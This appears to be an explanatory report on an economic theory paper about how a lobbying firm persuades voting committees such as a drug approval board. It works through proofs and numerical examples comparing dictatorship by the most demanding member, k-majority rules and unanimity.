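Even the lenient member does best when the strict member decides alone, as on the board that could not investigate. Any of the three members, deciding alone, would approve every good medicine, so the choice of who decides affects only the approval of bad ones.

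### Who is the most demanding member?

On this board, the member who most fears a bad medicine is also the most demanding. This always holds when members have the same investigation costs. An investigation is useful to a member inclined to enact only because it may give her a reason to block. If her belief then falls to q, below t, blocking saves her 1 − q/t, which is larger for a member with a higher t. So at any belief where a lenient member would rather investigate than enact at once, a stricter member with the same costs would not enact at once either.

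When members' research costs differ, the most demanding member can be someone else. Suppose a board has two members, a pharmacologist with her own laboratory and a lay member. The pharmacologist has u = 1 and low research costs, while the lay member has u = 1/4 and research costs ten times as high.

| | Pharmacologist | Lay member |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference threshold t | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Price of information κ | 1.25 | 12.5 |
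| Persuasion threshold b | 0.9 | 0.825 |
| Bad medicines approved if she is dictator | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Lay member's payoff if she is dictator | 0.056 | 0.015 |

The pharmacologist would approve a medicine that was as likely to be bad as good if she had no way to learn more. But because she can easily learn more, she will approve one without checking it only if she is already 90 percent sure it is good. The lay member needs to be 80 percent sure to approve a medicine, but once she is slightly surer than that, she doesn't find more research worthwhile. The firm therefore has to give the pharmacologist better evidence than it would give the lay member. The lay member expects to gain more than three times as much from letting her more lenient colleague decide as from deciding herself.

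This happens only if the gap in costs is large. If the pharmacologist's κ were above about 1.54, the lay member would be the more demanding of the two. If it were 1 or less, the pharmacologist would insist on certainty, and the firm's best option would be to run a perfect trial. One such member is enough for the whole board to make the best possible decisions, and she wouldn't have to do any research.

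To apply the theorem, a designer has to know which member has the highest persuasion threshold, but not how high it is. The ranking of members doesn't depend on the prior, so the same member is the right dictator for a promising medicine and a doubtful one, as long as the members' gains, losses and research costs stay the same. Adding a member either leaves the highest threshold unchanged or raises it, so it never makes decisions worse under this rule. The committee therefore has no best size, whereas it had one when members had to do the research themselves.

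### Why any other committee accepts the same evidence

Under the dictatorship of the most demanding member, the committee already enacts every good policy and its members spend nothing on investigation. Another rule could do better only if the committee enacted fewer bad policies under it. To see why none does, let b* be the highest persuasion threshold on the committee, which is 0.925 on the three-member board. Suppose the committee uses another rule, but the lobbyist still runs the trial designed for the most demanding member. What does the committee do when the trial leaves everyone at b*?

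Akkar proves that there is an equilibrium in which no member investigates and their votes enact the policy. If all members but one behave this way, they know nothing beyond the public result, so the remaining member can learn nothing from their votes. Her persuasion threshold is at most b*, and her indifference threshold is no higher than that. Without further research, she therefore wants the policy enacted and votes for it.

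She has no reason to do any research before voting. She wouldn't do it if she were deciding alone, because b* is at least her own persuasion threshold. On a committee, the same research takes her just as much effort and can't be worth more to her. If she got bad news when deciding alone, she could block the policy, but on a committee she can only vote against it, and her colleagues' votes may enact it anyway.

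Let m be the lowest probability of enactment she can bring about with her own vote when the others vote for the policy. If she has a veto, m is 0. Under simple majority on a board of three, m is 1, because her colleagues' two votes are enough. A rule with a lottery can put m anywhere in between. Her expected payoff from the decision, before research costs, depends on her final belief q as follows.

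| Final belief | Deciding alone, W(q) | On the committee | Difference, d(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q at least t | (q − t)/t | (q − t)/t | 0 |
| q below t | 0 | m(q − t)/t | m(q − t)/t |

As q rises, the difference d(q) increases in a straight line with slope m/t until it reaches 0 at t, then stays at 0. If m is 0, d(q) is 0 throughout. The slope never increases, so d is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over a spread of beliefs is at most its value at the average belief. Any investigation that starts at b* leaves her with beliefs that average b*, so the average of d(q) is at most d(b*), which is 0.

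On the committee, her net gain from investigating is therefore

average of [W(q) + d(q)] − W(b*) − cost ≤ average of W(q) − W(b*) − cost ≤ 0.

The second inequality holds because the middle expression is her net gain from the same investigation if she decided alone, and at b* no investigation would give her a positive net gain. The conclusion also follows without Jensen's inequality, since d(q) is never positive.

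For example, suppose the strict member is at 0.925 and considers an investigation that would leave her at 0.7 one time in ten and at 0.95 otherwise. With κ = 2.5, the investigation would cost her 0.014. If she were deciding alone, it would be worth 0.0125, because one time in ten she would block the medicine and save 0.125. If voting no only halved the chance of approval, it would be worth about 0.006. If her colleagues' two votes were enough for approval, it would be worth nothing.

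The revised paper has three slips that could confuse a reader checking this proof, but correcting them leaves the theorem intact. Akkar writes that each member's persuasion threshold is at least the highest one, when the argument needs "at most". Akkar also describes the difference d(q) as decreasing above t, when it is flat there. At the end of the proof, Akkar writes that the dictatorship never blocks a bad policy, when this should be a good policy.

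The proof requires that at least one combination of votes enacts the policy with certainty, which is true of every k-majority rule. This condition excludes a rule that blocks everything, which would approve fewer bad medicines than the dictatorship but no good ones.

### Why the additional enactments are bad policies

With probability p/b*, the lobbyist's trial leaves the committee with belief b*. In the equilibrium just described, the committee enacts the policy at that belief, so the lobbyist can get it enacted with at least this probability under every voting rule. On the three-member board, this probability is 43.2 percent, though under some rules the firm can do better with a different trial. The argument relies on selecting the lobbyist-preferred equilibrium, because there may be others in which members investigate at b*.

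It remains to show that a rule that enacts at least as often must also enact at least as many bad policies. The overall probability of enactment combines the probabilities for good and bad policies, so

P(enact | bad) = [P(enact) − p · P(enact | good)] / (1 − p).

Under the other rule, P(enact) is at least p/b* and P(enact | good) is at most 1, so P(enact | bad) is at least (p/b* − p)/(1 − p), its value under the dictatorship. If the other rule sometimes blocks good policies, P(enact | bad) must be even higher to keep P(enact) at or above p/b*.

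Suppose another rule leads the board to approve only 90 percent of good medicines. The firm still wins approval at least 43.2 percent of the time. Good medicines account for 36 percentage points of this, so bad ones must account for at least 7.2 points. The board therefore approves at least 12 percent of bad medicines, compared with 5.4 percent when the strict member decides.

Costs are also zero under the dictatorship, so no other rule can have lower costs. This completes the proof for priors below b*. If the prior is b* or higher, the committee enacts everything without a trial under the dictatorship, and the same equilibrium exists under any other rule.

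### Why stronger evidence never helps the lobbyist

A second result, Akkar's Proposition 2, concerns how much evidence a lobbyist might supply under other rules. It uses David Blackwell's standard comparison, in which one experiment is more informative than another if someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the result of the first. Equivalently, the more informative experiment gives the same beliefs as running the other one and then a follow-up test.

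According to the proposition, the lobbyist gains nothing under any voting rule by replacing the trial designed for the most demanding member with a more informative one. The original trial leaves the committee's belief that the policy is good at either 0 or b*. At 0, everyone knows the policy is bad, so a follow-up test can't change anyone's belief. At b*, the committee already enacts the policy, so a follow-up test can only put enactment at risk. For example, if the firm followed every pass with a test that revealed the whole truth, its chance of approval would fall from 43.2 percent to 40 percent.

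This doesn't cover every trial the lobbyist could run. A trial that leaves the board's belief at either 0.2 or 0.95 is more convincing than the original when it passes, but less conclusive when it fails. Neither trial is more informative in Blackwell's sense, so the proposition doesn't compare them.

More importantly, the proposition covers only the lobbyist's evidence. Under another rule, the lobbyist might run a weaker trial, but the members might have more reason to do their own research. The committee could then have more total evidence than the dictator and might make better decisions. To prove the theorem, Akkar has to rule this out as well.

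Suppose a designer found a rule under which the firm ran a weak trial and the members then did so much research that they approved every good medicine and only 2 percent of bad ones. The firm would win approval 41.2 percent of the time. It could instead run the trial that leaves the board's probability that the medicine is good at either 0 or 0.925, after which nobody would do research, and win approval 43.2 percent of the time. The firm would switch, so the rule could not produce those decisions in equilibrium.

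The same reasoning applies to any improvement on the dictatorship. The dictatorship never blocks a good policy, so the committee can make better decisions only by blocking more bad ones. Fewer policies would then be enacted, so the lobbyist always wants to prevent the improvement and can always choose a trial that does.

Elaborate rules for encouraging research have the same problem. On the board of five, for example, the rule reverses a 3–2 vote one time in ten. If the firm's trial has brought everyone to b* and the other four members are going to vote yes, one member's no vote only changes the result from 5–0 to 4–1, and both results stand. The rule gives her more influence when her colleagues are divided, but the firm ensures that they all vote the same way.

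### The two earlier lines of advice

Earlier research seemed to offer conflicting advice to a board that can investigate and also faces a lobbyist. Persico and others who studied committees without a lobbyist looked for a rule that gives members a reason to investigate, while Alonso and Câmara recommended unanimity for like-minded members who cannot investigate.

In Akkar's model, a committee needs to be hard to persuade, as Alonso and Câmara argued. The voters in Alonso and Câmara's model like rules requiring more consensus only because such rules lead the politician to provide better evidence. If so, a single demanding member is enough to get that evidence, and requiring the others to agree adds nothing.

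How hard the most demanding member is to persuade depends on how much she would gain from investigating, which was the main concern of the work on committees without a lobbyist. When she decides alone, her vote always matters and no colleague's research can replace hers, so she has the strongest incentive to investigate that any voting rule can give her. The lobbyist has to provide enough evidence to outweigh that incentive, so her ability to investigate affects the decision even though she never uses it.

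Alonso and Câmara describe the choice between voting rules as a trade-off between control and information, since a rule that demands more consensus may block too many proposals. This trade-off disappears when every policy is either good or bad and the lobbyist can design any trial. The lenient and middle members give up all control to the strict member, but she never blocks a medicine that they would want if they knew the truth.

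This changes if the firm stays away. At a prior of 0.4, the strict member is too pessimistic to investigate, so as dictator she blocks every medicine immediately and everyone gets 0. The middle member would do the same. The lenient member would investigate, and a quarter of the time she would reach a belief of 0.7 and approve the medicine. After paying for her research, she would expect 0.025. The middle member would expect 0.042, and the strict member would expect to lose 0.031.

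Two of the three members therefore prefer to have the lenient member in charge when there is no firm, but all three prefer the strict member when there is one. With the strict member as dictator, the firm's arrival raises the lenient member's expected payoff from 0 to 0.368, the middle member's to 0.234 and the strict member's to 0.068, although the firm cares only about getting its medicine approved. Persico's question about how to get members to do research is still the right one for a board that has to find its own evidence.

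## How k-majority rules and unanimity rank when members can investigate

A board may be unwilling to let one member decide alone, even if that would be best for every member, and must then choose how many votes approval requires. Akkar shows that no k-majority rule can beat dictatorship by the most demanding member, but does not rank these rules against one another. The ranking below is this report's own, derived from Akkar's model.

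The main example is again the three-member drug board with a prior of 0.4 and a quadratic research cost of κ = 2.5. Its members have indifference thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and persuasion thresholds of 0.7, 0.767 and 0.925.

### Voting yes because it makes no difference

Suppose approval takes two votes out of three, and every member plans to vote yes whatever she believes. If one member switched to no, the medicine would still pass two to one. No member can gain by switching, and none has any reason to do research, so this is an equilibrium in which the firm doesn't need to run a trial.

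The same equilibrium exists under every k-majority rule short of unanimity, because N yes votes are at least one more than the rule requires. In the lobbyist-preferred equilibrium, the committee therefore enacts every policy, good or bad. Whether the rule requires one vote or two, the lenient member expects to lose 0.2, the middle member 0.33 and the strict member 0.5.

This equilibrium does not exist under unanimity. If the other two members always vote yes, the third can block the medicine on her own, and at a belief of 0.4 she prefers to block it because approving it would give her an expected loss.

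Akkar calls such voting strategies odd and notes that excluding them would not change the theorem, because its proof never needs a member to vote against her own preference. But ranking k-majority rules requires some restriction on voting strategies, because without one the rules below unanimity cannot be told apart. Alonso and Câmara assume that each voter chooses the option she prefers, and the same assumption works here at beliefs where nobody investigates. From now on, we assume that if no member has private information, each votes yes when the public belief is at least her indifference threshold, and no otherwise.

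### The belief each rule requires

The board approves the medicine without doing its own research only if the firm's evidence is strong enough that at least k members vote yes and none wants to investigate. Let t₍ₖ₎ be the k-th lowest of the members' indifference thresholds. If the trial leaves every member with belief r and nobody investigates, at least k members vote yes only when r is at least t₍ₖ₎. Whether members are content not to investigate depends on how many yes votes there are.

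If r is at least t₍ₖ₊₁₎, then at least k + 1 members vote yes, and the medicine needs only k votes to be approved. No single member can change the result, so nobody would do research.

If r is at least t₍ₖ₎ but below t₍ₖ₊₁₎, exactly k members vote yes. Any of them could block the medicine by changing her vote, so each is in the same position as a member deciding alone. She is willing to vote yes without investigating only if r is at least her persuasion threshold. The members voting no can't affect the result, so they don't investigate either.

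The board therefore approves without research once the belief reaches the smaller of two numbers:

required belief = min { t₍ₖ₊₁₎ , highest persuasion threshold among the first k members }.

Unanimity requires every member's vote, so there is no member k + 1 to provide a spare one. The required belief is therefore the highest persuasion threshold on the committee, the same as when the most demanding member is dictator.

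If the prior p is below the required belief R, the firm can win approval with probability p/R, as it could from a single member. This gives the following results for the drug board.

| Votes required | Threshold of the next member | Highest persuasion threshold among the first k | Required belief | Chance of approval, at least | Bad medicines approved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 44.4% |
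| 2 | 0.8 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 52.2% | 20.3% |
| 3 | None | 0.925 | 0.925 | 43.2% | 5.4% |

The last two columns are lower bounds. The firm can always achieve the value in the first of these, but it might do better with a different trial that is followed by some research by the board. Any additional approvals must be of bad medicines, as in the proof of Akkar's theorem, so the last column is also a lower bound.

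The required belief never falls when the rule demands one more vote. With k votes it is at most t₍ₖ₊₁₎. With k + 1 votes it is at least t₍ₖ₊₁₎, because the board can't approve without research unless member k + 1 is willing to vote yes. Judged by these floors, a stricter rule is therefore always at least as good, whatever the members' research costs.

Alonso and Câmara's voters, who cannot investigate, rank the rules in the same order. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) finds a similar pattern when the lobbyist does not know exactly how demanding each voter is. Under a condition on how voters' standards vary, the lobbyist provides more information when the rule requires more votes or when the same number of votes must come from a smaller electorate.

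### What a spare vote does to research

If the lenient member decided alone, she would investigate at any belief between 0.3 and 0.7. But when approval takes one vote, the firm only has to raise the belief to 0.6, because the middle member is then willing to vote yes as well. The lenient member could no longer stop the medicine if her research turned up bad news, so she doesn't investigate.

This limits how much the board can gain from cheaper research. The next table gives the lowest possible approval rate for bad medicines at several research costs.

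| Price of research κ | One vote required | Two votes required | Three votes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot investigate | 66.7% | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.9% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 | 44.4% | 20.3% | 5.4% |
| 1.5625 | 44.4% | 16.7% | 0% |

If one vote is enough, lowering the research cost κ below 5 has no further effect on the floor. If two votes are required, the floor stops falling at about κ = 2.1, when the required belief reaches the strict member's indifference threshold of 0.8. However low κ goes after that, the firm can still run a trial that gets one bad medicine in six past the board, because all three members vote yes at 0.8 and each knows that her colleagues' votes are enough. The floor falls to zero only under unanimity.

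The effect is largest when members are alike. Suppose a board has five members, all with an indifference threshold of 0.8 and κ = 2.5. Once the belief reaches 0.8, all five are willing to vote yes. If the rule requires four or fewer votes, the board has at least one vote to spare, so it approves at least 16.7 percent of bad medicines, the same rate as if no member could investigate. If the rule requires five votes, the required belief rises to 0.925 and the minimum share of bad medicines approved falls to 5.4 percent.

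A k-majority rule can also approve more bad medicines than unanimity when one member's yes vote makes another member's research pointless. On the two-member board from the previous section, the pharmacologist has an indifference threshold of 0.5, but she is so good at research that her persuasion threshold is 0.9. The lay member's thresholds are 0.8 and 0.825. If either member can approve a medicine, the required belief is 0.8, because at that belief the lay member votes yes and the pharmacologist has no reason to investigate. The board then approves at least 16.7 percent of bad medicines, compared with at least 7.4 percent if both members have to agree.

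All these floors come from the equilibrium that suits the firm best. With cheap research and a two-vote rule, other equilibria may exist in which members do investigate at 0.8 because they expect their colleagues to, and the board may then make better decisions.

### The most that unanimity can let through

Floors alone can't show that one rule is better than another. The floor for unanimity is 5.4 percent, but that doesn't rule out a cleverer trial that would let the firm get 30 percent of bad medicines approved.

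The strict member's veto rules this out. She can always vote no without doing any research, which blocks the medicine and gives her 0, so no equilibrium under unanimity leaves her with an expected loss. Let g be the share of good medicines that the board approves, and h the share of bad ones. She gains 1/4 from a good medicine and loses 1 from a bad one, so

0.4 × g × 1/4 ≥ 0.6 × h.

This means h is at most g/6, or 16.7 percent. It is at least 20.3 percent when approval takes two votes and at least 44.4 percent when approval takes one. So on this board, unanimity lets through fewer bad medicines than either of the other rules, whichever trial the firm chooses.

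The argument works for any committee in the model. Under every k-majority rule except unanimity, the required belief is at most t₍ₖ₊₁₎, which is at most the highest indifference threshold on the committee. The lobbyist can therefore do at least as well as it would if it had to persuade only the member with that threshold and she couldn't do research. Under unanimity it can do no better than that, because this member has a veto. The committee therefore never enacts more bad policies under unanimity than under any other k-majority rule.

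With a quadratic research cost, unanimity is strictly better if the prior is below the highest indifference threshold. To reach the ceiling of 16.7 percent, the firm would have to leave the strict member exactly indifferent when her vote decides the outcome. A little research would then be worth more to her than it costs, so she would do some, and the firm would fall short of the ceiling.

Even if unanimity blocks some good medicines that the other rules approve, the board still approves at least 86.5 percent of good medicines. The firm can get an overall approval rate of at least 43.2 percent under unanimity, so it would not choose a trial that yields less. By the inequality above, approvals of bad medicines are at most a quarter of approvals of good ones, so good medicines must account for at least 34.6 of the 43.2 percentage points. Since 40 percent of all medicines are good, this is at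 least 86.5 percent of the good ones. If the firm uses the trial that raises the belief to 0.925, the board approves all of them.

The strict member always likes unanimity at least as well as any other k-majority rule. On this board, she expects at least 0 under unanimity and a loss of at least 0.022 under simple majority. The bounds don't quite settle which rule her colleagues prefer. Before research costs, the lenient member could expect as little as about 0.26 under unanimity, and she could expect as much as 0.28 under simple majority. If the firm's best trial under unanimity is the one that raises the belief to 0.925, her payoff is 0.37 and she clearly prefers unanimity.

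For a five-member board lobbied by a firm, this suggests requiring five votes instead of three if the main worry is approving bad medicines. The usual advice is the opposite for a board that must find all its own evidence. When a firm lobbies the board, the voting rule matters mostly because of the research members would do if the firm's evidence were too weak. Under unanimity, any member could block approval based on what she found, so the firm has to provide enough evidence to keep all five from looking.

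### When unanimity falls short of dictatorship

The required belief is the same under unanimity as under the dictatorship of the most demanding member. The two rules are equivalent when members cannot investigate, but they can differ when members can, because under unanimity one member may rely on another's research instead of threatening to do her own.

Suppose a two-member board has a prior of 0.4. Member A is the strict member from before, with an indifference threshold of 0.8 and κ = 2.5. Member B has an indifference threshold of 0.6. Investigating costs her nothing as long as no result can raise her belief above 0.9, but an investigation that could raise it further costs too much to be worthwhile. She might be a toxicologist who can easily look up known hazards. Her search exposes most of the dangerous medicines, but passing it doesn't prove that a medicine is good.

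One cost function that fits the model is c(q) = 0 up to a belief of 0.9 and c(q) = 2(q − 0.9) above it. If B decided alone, she would investigate from any belief between 0 and 0.9 and end up with a belief of either 0 or 0.9. Her persuasion threshold is therefore 0.9. A's threshold is 0.925, which makes A the most demanding member.

Suppose both must approve, and the firm publishes nothing. In one equilibrium, B investigates and votes yes if her belief rises to 0.9, while A votes yes without investigating. B's belief must average 0.4, so it reaches 0.9 with probability 0.4/0.9, or 44.4 percent. Every good medicine passes her check, and so do 7.4 percent of bad ones.

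B is doing what she would do if she were a dictator, since A always votes yes. But is A content to vote yes without checking anything herself? Her vote matters only if B also votes yes, and in those cases the medicine is good with probability 0.9, which is above her indifference threshold of 0.8. Voting yes gives her an expected payoff of

0.4 × 1/4 − 0.6 × 0.074 = 0.056,

whereas voting no gives her 0.

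She might still do better by investigating and voting no after bad news. Suppose her own research would leave her with belief q, before she takes B's vote into account. Compared with voting yes, a no vote avoids a loss of 1 if the medicine is bad and has passed B's check, and gives up a gain of 1/4 if it is good. The saving is

0.074 × (1 − q) − q/4,

which is positive only if q is below 0.229. Under her quadratic cost, each result that leaves her at q adds 2.5 × (0.4 − q)² to the cost of the research, weighted by the probability of that result.

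| A's belief after bad news | Saving from voting no | Addition to research cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| 0.229 | 0 | 0.073 |

The cost exceeds the saving at every belief in this range, and good news doesn't change A's vote, so no investigation is worthwhile for her. The general formula gives the same answer: when B checks, research could lead A to approve a medicine more carefully, instead of simply voting yes, only if she started from a belief below 0.261, and she starts at 0.4.

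The firm can therefore win approval at least 44.4 percent of the time under unanimity, compared with 43.2 percent if A decides alone.

| | Both must approve | A decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at which the board approves | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| Good medicines approved | 100% | 100% |
| Bad medicines approved | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| A's expected payoff | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| B's expected payoff | 0.222 | 0.234 |

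Even B is better off without a vote. Unanimity produces the same outcome as making B dictator, so A's veto has no effect here.

The timing explains why A behaves differently under the two rules. If she knew that B had voted yes, her belief would be 0.9, which is below her persuasion threshold, and she would do more research before agreeing. But on this board she has to decide whether to do more research before she knows how B will vote. B blocks the medicine more than half the time, and then any further research she had done would be wasted.

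The firm takes advantage of this by staying silent. Suppose it instead ran a trial as informative as B's check, leaving everyone with a belief of either 0 or 0.9. After a pass, B would have nothing left to investigate and would vote yes. A would then investigate, knowing that her vote was decisive. She would approve 90 percent of the time, so the firm's overall chance of approval would fall from 44.4 to 40 percent. A lobbyist loses nothing by producing the evidence itself when it faces a single decision-maker with this kind of research cost, but with a committee it may do better to leave the work to a member whose colleagues will trust her.

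The example needs a helper whose checks are convincing enough for A, but less convincing than the evidence A would demand for herself. The original three-member board has nobody like that. The middle member stops investigating at 0.767, so her approval alone would not satisfy a strict colleague who needs 0.8. The firm therefore can't use the simplest strategy, though this doesn't rule out equilibria in which several members do some research.

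### A second veto that helps the lobbyist

If A had started as the only member, adding B with a veto would have raised the firm's chance of approval. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus building*, found the same effect in a different model, where a sponsor has a detailed report on a project and decides which committee members may see it. Reading the report has a fixed cost and tells a member for certain whether she would gain from the project. Members' gains can be related without being identical.

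Suppose that each member gains or loses 1 from the project, and that reading the report costs 0.2. A member with a 15 percent chance of gaining would never read it, because even if she then approved only when she was sure to gain, her expected payoff would be 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05. If she decides alone, she always refuses. Now suppose there is also a second member with a veto, who has a 25 percent chance of gaining and always gains when the first member does. The second member finds the report worth reading. If she approves, the first member's chance of gaining rises to 0.15/0.25 = 60 percent, so the first member votes yes without reading it. Requiring two people's consent instead of one's therefore raises the sponsor's chance of success from 0 to 25 percent.

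Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It requires that learning one member would gain makes the other think she is more likely to gain too. If their gains are independent, the persuader has to convince each member separately, as if she were deciding alone. In Akkar's model all members agree on which policies are good, so they have especially good reason to rely on a colleague.

Bardhi and Guo attribute the benefit of the extra veto to the cost of investigating. In their own model, where members learn at no cost, adding members always hurts the lobbyist.

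A sponsor who controls access to the report can exploit this reliance further. Suppose two members each have a 40 percent chance of gaining from the project, which rises to 80 percent if the other gains. If one reads the report and the other follows her vote, the project passes 40 percent of the time. When it passes, the follower has an 80 percent chance of gaining, which is more than she needs to vote yes. Caillaud and Tirole show that the sponsor can get the project passed more often by keeping members unsure whether anyone has read the report.

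In this example the sponsor's best plan is to give the report to one member or the other, each with probability 0.3125, and to nobody the rest of the time. A member who doesn't receive it can't tell whether her colleague did. Her expected gain if the colleague has read it and approved the project offsets her expected loss if neither has read it, so she is just willing to vote yes. The project now passes 62.5 percent of the time, and in more than a third of cases both members approve it without reading the report. They could prevent this by telling each other before the vote that neither had seen it.

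## Which assumptions the result depends on

Akkar ends the paper by discussing which of the model's assumptions the dictatorship theorem needs. Some of them matter more than that discussion suggests. Numerical examples below without a citation are this report's own, calculated from Akkar's model.

### If members expect each other to investigate

In Akkar's proof, the committee enacts the policy without research once the lobbyist has raised the belief to b*, the persuasion threshold of the most demanding member. Each member accepts this because she expects her colleagues to do no research either. If she expected them to do research, she might want to do some herself.

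Suppose a board has two strict members, each with an indifference threshold of 0.8 and κ = 2.5, and either can approve a medicine alone. The firm's trial has left both with a belief of 0.925. If neither investigates, both vote yes, and neither could block the medicine by switching to no, so research is worth nothing to either of them.

Now suppose that each member looks for proof that the medicine is good and votes yes only if she finds it. A member's vote then matters only when her colleague has found no proof. This always happens if the medicine is bad, and 35 percent of the time if it is good. In those cases, the probability that the medicine is good is

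(0.925 × 0.351) / (0.925 × 0.351 + 0.075) ≈ 0.81.

That is just above her indifference threshold, where research is most useful. Her best investigation has a 60 percent chance of leaving her certain that the medicine is good, and otherwise leaves her with a belief of 0.81. This is what she expects her colleague to do, so both patterns of behaviour are equilibria.

| After a pass that leaves the belief at 0.925 | Neither investigates | Both investigate |
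|---|---|---|
| Good medicines approved | 100% | 88% |
| Bad medicines approved | 100% | 0% |
| Research cost for each member | 0 | 0.021 |
| Each member's payoff after research costs | 0.156 | 0.182 |

If the firm expects both members to investigate, this trial wins approval only 35 percent of the time, whereas a perfect trial would win it 40 percent of the time. The members can respond in a similar way at every belief between 0.675 and 1, so no trial wins approval more than 40 percent of the time. The firm then does best to run a perfect trial, and the board approves every good medicine and no bad ones without either member having to investigate. One strict member deciding alone would approve 5.4 percent of bad medicines.

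For this board, the theorem's conclusion fails if members play the equilibrium that is worst for the firm. In the lobbyist-preferred equilibrium, the board approves at least 16.7 percent of bad medicines under the same one-vote rule. A dictator has only one way to behave because she has no colleagues whose research could affect hers, but the performance of other rules can depend heavily on what members expect of each other.

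Akkar acknowledges that such equilibria may exist and leaves them to future work. The paper compares them to the "encouragement effect" in Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), where people repeatedly try an uncertain option and learn from each other's results. Each person is tempted to let the others experiment, but also has a reason to experiment more now, because the others may respond with experiments of their own and she will learn from those sooner. Akkar's members investigate because their colleagues' votes will reflect new information. They cannot encourage one another as Bolton and Harris describe, because they investigate at the same time and never see each other's results.

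Pavan and Tirole (2026), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, give a general test for when a game can have several equilibria of this kind. Two patterns of research can both be equilibria at some research costs if and only if every player gains at least as much from switching to the second pattern when the others follow the second as when they follow the first. On the two-member board, research is worth nothing to a member whose colleague votes yes regardless, and 0.046 to one whose colleague investigates. The cost of research is 0.021, which lies between these two values.

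The result depends on which equilibrium the players are assumed to reach. Akkar judges each rule by the equilibrium the lobbyist likes best, which is a cautious choice from the committee's point of view. But members who could talk beforehand would have a reason to choose a different one. In the example, each member is better off if both investigate, even after the firm has published its result. A cautious lobbyist might also plan for the equilibrium it likes least. *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, develops a method that allows for this and applies it to an investment game.

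### When the lobbyist has no best trial

An equilibrium also requires the lobbyist to have a best experiment. Under a dictatorship, the lobbyist always has one, which Akkar's Lemma 1 describes. Under other rules, it may not have one, because its chance of success may jump at certain beliefs, and it may be able to keep gaining by moving closer to such a belief without reaching it.

In *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition*, Montes (2025) shows that the lobbyist has a best experiment if members' research costs meet a stronger version of Akkar's condition and members always play the equilibrium the lobbyist prefers. Montes also gives an example where the costs meet only Akkar's original condition and the lobbyist has no best experiment, even though members play the lobbyist's preferred equilibrium.

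This gap barely weakens the theorem. The trial designed for the most demanding member still wins approval with probability p/b* under every rule. A lobbyist who chose a trial close to the best would do at least about as well, so the committee would enact at least about as many bad policies as the dictator would.

### When the lobbyist can run only certain trials

Akkar calls the lobbyist's freedom to run any experiment at no cost "a very powerful assumption" and a key driver of the results. Proposition 3 weakens it by allowing the lobbyist only a short list of experiments, provided the list includes the one that leaves the committee's belief at either 0 or b*. When the most demanding member decides, that experiment is the lobbyist's best possible experiment, so it is also the best on the list. Under any other rule, the lobbyist can still use it to win approval with probability p/b*. The rest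 of the proof then works as before.

If the list leaves that experiment out, the theorem can fail. In Akkar's counterexample, the prior is 0.5 and the committee has two members, with u = 1/4 and u = 2/3. Their indifference thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6. Research costs are high enough that neither member ever investigates, so these are also their persuasion thresholds. The lobbyist can choose between two trials. The first moves the belief to 0.2 or 0.8, and the second moves it to 0 or 0.6.

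If the stricter member decides, the second trial is useless to the lobbyist, because even a pass leaves her belief that the policy is good below 0.8. The lobbyist therefore runs the first trial, which passes half the time. Her belief after a pass is 0.8, so a good policy passes with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 4/5, and a bad one with probability 1/5.

If the more lenient member decides, either trial can persuade her. The lobbyist prefers the second because the policy then passes with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. Under that trial, every good policy passes, along with two-thirds of the bad ones.

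| | Stricter member decides | More lenient member decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trial leaves the belief at | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0 or 0.6 |
| Good policies enacted | 4/5 | All |
| Bad policies blocked | 4/5 | 1/3 |
| Stricter member's payoff | 0 | −0.208 |
| More lenient member's payoff | 0.167 | 0 |

Neither dictatorship dominates the other, because the stricter member makes fewer mistakes with bad policies and the more lenient member makes fewer with good ones. Both members still prefer the stricter one to decide, because it gives them higher payoffs. But someone who valued a good policy enough to accept one with a 30 percent chance of being good (u above 7/3) would prefer the more lenient member to decide.

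The members themselves can disagree if the firm cannot choose the trial. Suppose the regulator prescribes a trial that is right 80 percent of the time, and the three-member drug board again has a prior of 0.4 and κ = 2.5. A pass raises the belief to 0.73. The lenient member would approve at once, while the other two would do some research first.

| Dictator | Good medicines approved | Bad medicines approved | Lenient member's payoff | Middle member's payoff | Strict member's payoff |
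|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.093 | −0.040 |
| Middle | 74% | 15% | 0.207 | 0.095 | −0.016 |
| Strict | 21% | 1% | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.003 |

When the trial is prescribed, the strict member blocks almost four out of five good medicines, because the firm, which has every reason to make sure that good medicines satisfy her, no longer designs the trial. Both of her colleagues then want the middle member to decide.

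Proposition 3 offers limited reassurance because it requires a trial that passes every good medicine, and a small or noisy trial cannot do that. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem should let the lobbyist choose its methods but make sure it publishes the results. The theorem also assumes that members can choose any investigation. If they can only buy a fixed-fee check, the lobbyist may be able to get around a member's threat to investigate.

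### Members who disagree about which policies are good

Akkar's members all want good policies enacted and bad ones blocked. Alonso and Câmara's example of a three-industry trade agreement shows what can happen when members don't share these aims. The trade agreement helps one industry, whose voter gains 1.1, while each of the other two voters loses 1. Alonso and Câmara used the example to study majority voting. This report adds the calculation for a dictatorship, which assumes that no voter can investigate.

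Suppose voter A decides alone. As shown earlier, the agreement then passes with probability 0.7. It passes whenever A's industry would win, which has probability 0.333, and in other cases with a total probability of 0.367. The first group of cases adds 1.1 × 0.333 to A's expected payoff and the second subtracts 0.367, so her expected payoff is 0.

Voters B and C each lose 1 when A's industry wins, which contributes −0.667 to their combined payoff. In the other cases, one of them gains 1.1 and the other loses 1, which adds 0.1 × 0.367 = 0.037. The total is −0.63, or an average of −0.315 each.

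| Voting rule | Chance of passing | A's payoff | Average payoff of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| A decides alone | 0.7 | 0 | −0.315 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

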